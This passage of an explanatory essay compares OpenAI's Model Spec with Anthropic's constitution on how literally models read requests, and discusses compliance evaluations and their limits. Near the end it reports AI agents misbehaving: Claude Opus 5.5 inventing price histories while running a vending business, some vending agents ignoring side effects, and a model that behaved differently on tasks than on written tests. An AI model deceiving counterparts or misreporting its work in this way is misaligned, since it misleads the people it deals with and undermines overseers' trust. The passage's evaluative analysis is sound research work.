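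Both documents reject purely literal obedience. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that follows instructions only literally, or "optimizes for immediate approval", fails in situations its users didn't anticipate. It also warns against the opposite mistake of privately deciding what someone "really" wants and substituting the model's own judgment. Anthropic likewise asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to the goals and unstated standards behind them.

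Under OpenAI's document, a model should help users reflect without deciding for them. If someone might regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes another example, in which a model compares job offers. The model can use the person's earlier remark that she wants predictable hours, as long as it states that assumption so she can correct it. This takes her less effort than answering a question.

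Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. Anthropic accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection. OpenAI's warning about immediate approval addresses much the same danger. According to Infobae, OpenAI's Spec also says that a model shouldn't adopt a slant merely because the user seems to want to hear it, though users can explicitly ask for one.

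The documents differ more in method. OpenAI relies on ranked rules, in which the company sets limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic puts more emphasis on character. Ranked rules are easier to check but can leave gaps. The October update made controlling side effects a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. If a user did so, the protection of a stranger who lost her gym place as a side effect would depend on the Spec's other rules against harm. Another new rule, which some vending agents would have broken, requires models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation, unless someone instructs them otherwise.

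Mowshowitz criticizes many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. This matters for semantic misalignment because a model needs little guidance when the literal request and the underlying goal agree.

### Whether the models comply

These documents state what the companies want, but training can fail to achieve it, as with any other objective. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring new training methods to help them absorb its principles.

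OpenAI had measured compliance with an earlier version of its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) gave models 596 short conversations that covered 225 points in the document. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Part of the rise since GPT-4o may reflect changes to the Spec after OpenAI trained that model.

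GPT-5 Thinking, the highest-scoring model, also graded the answers, including its own. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading instructions against human labels, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. They also caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight questions by importance or by how often such situations arise.

The test's bigger limitation is that it uses simple, everyday text conversations. Many failures in this field occur when an agent has tools, a long task and a score to raise. A model could do very well on written questions about the Spec and still violate it while carrying out a task, as GPT-5.6 Sol's contrasting results on Ozer and Nti's written dilemmas and coding tasks suggest.

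A model that behaves well in one kind of work may not behave well in another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the coding experiment, but it invented price histories when it ran a vending business. The constitution's instructions about honesty were presumably the same in both cases, but the coding agent had an acceptable way to report failure. The vending agent had a balance to maximize and suppliers who couldn't check its claims.
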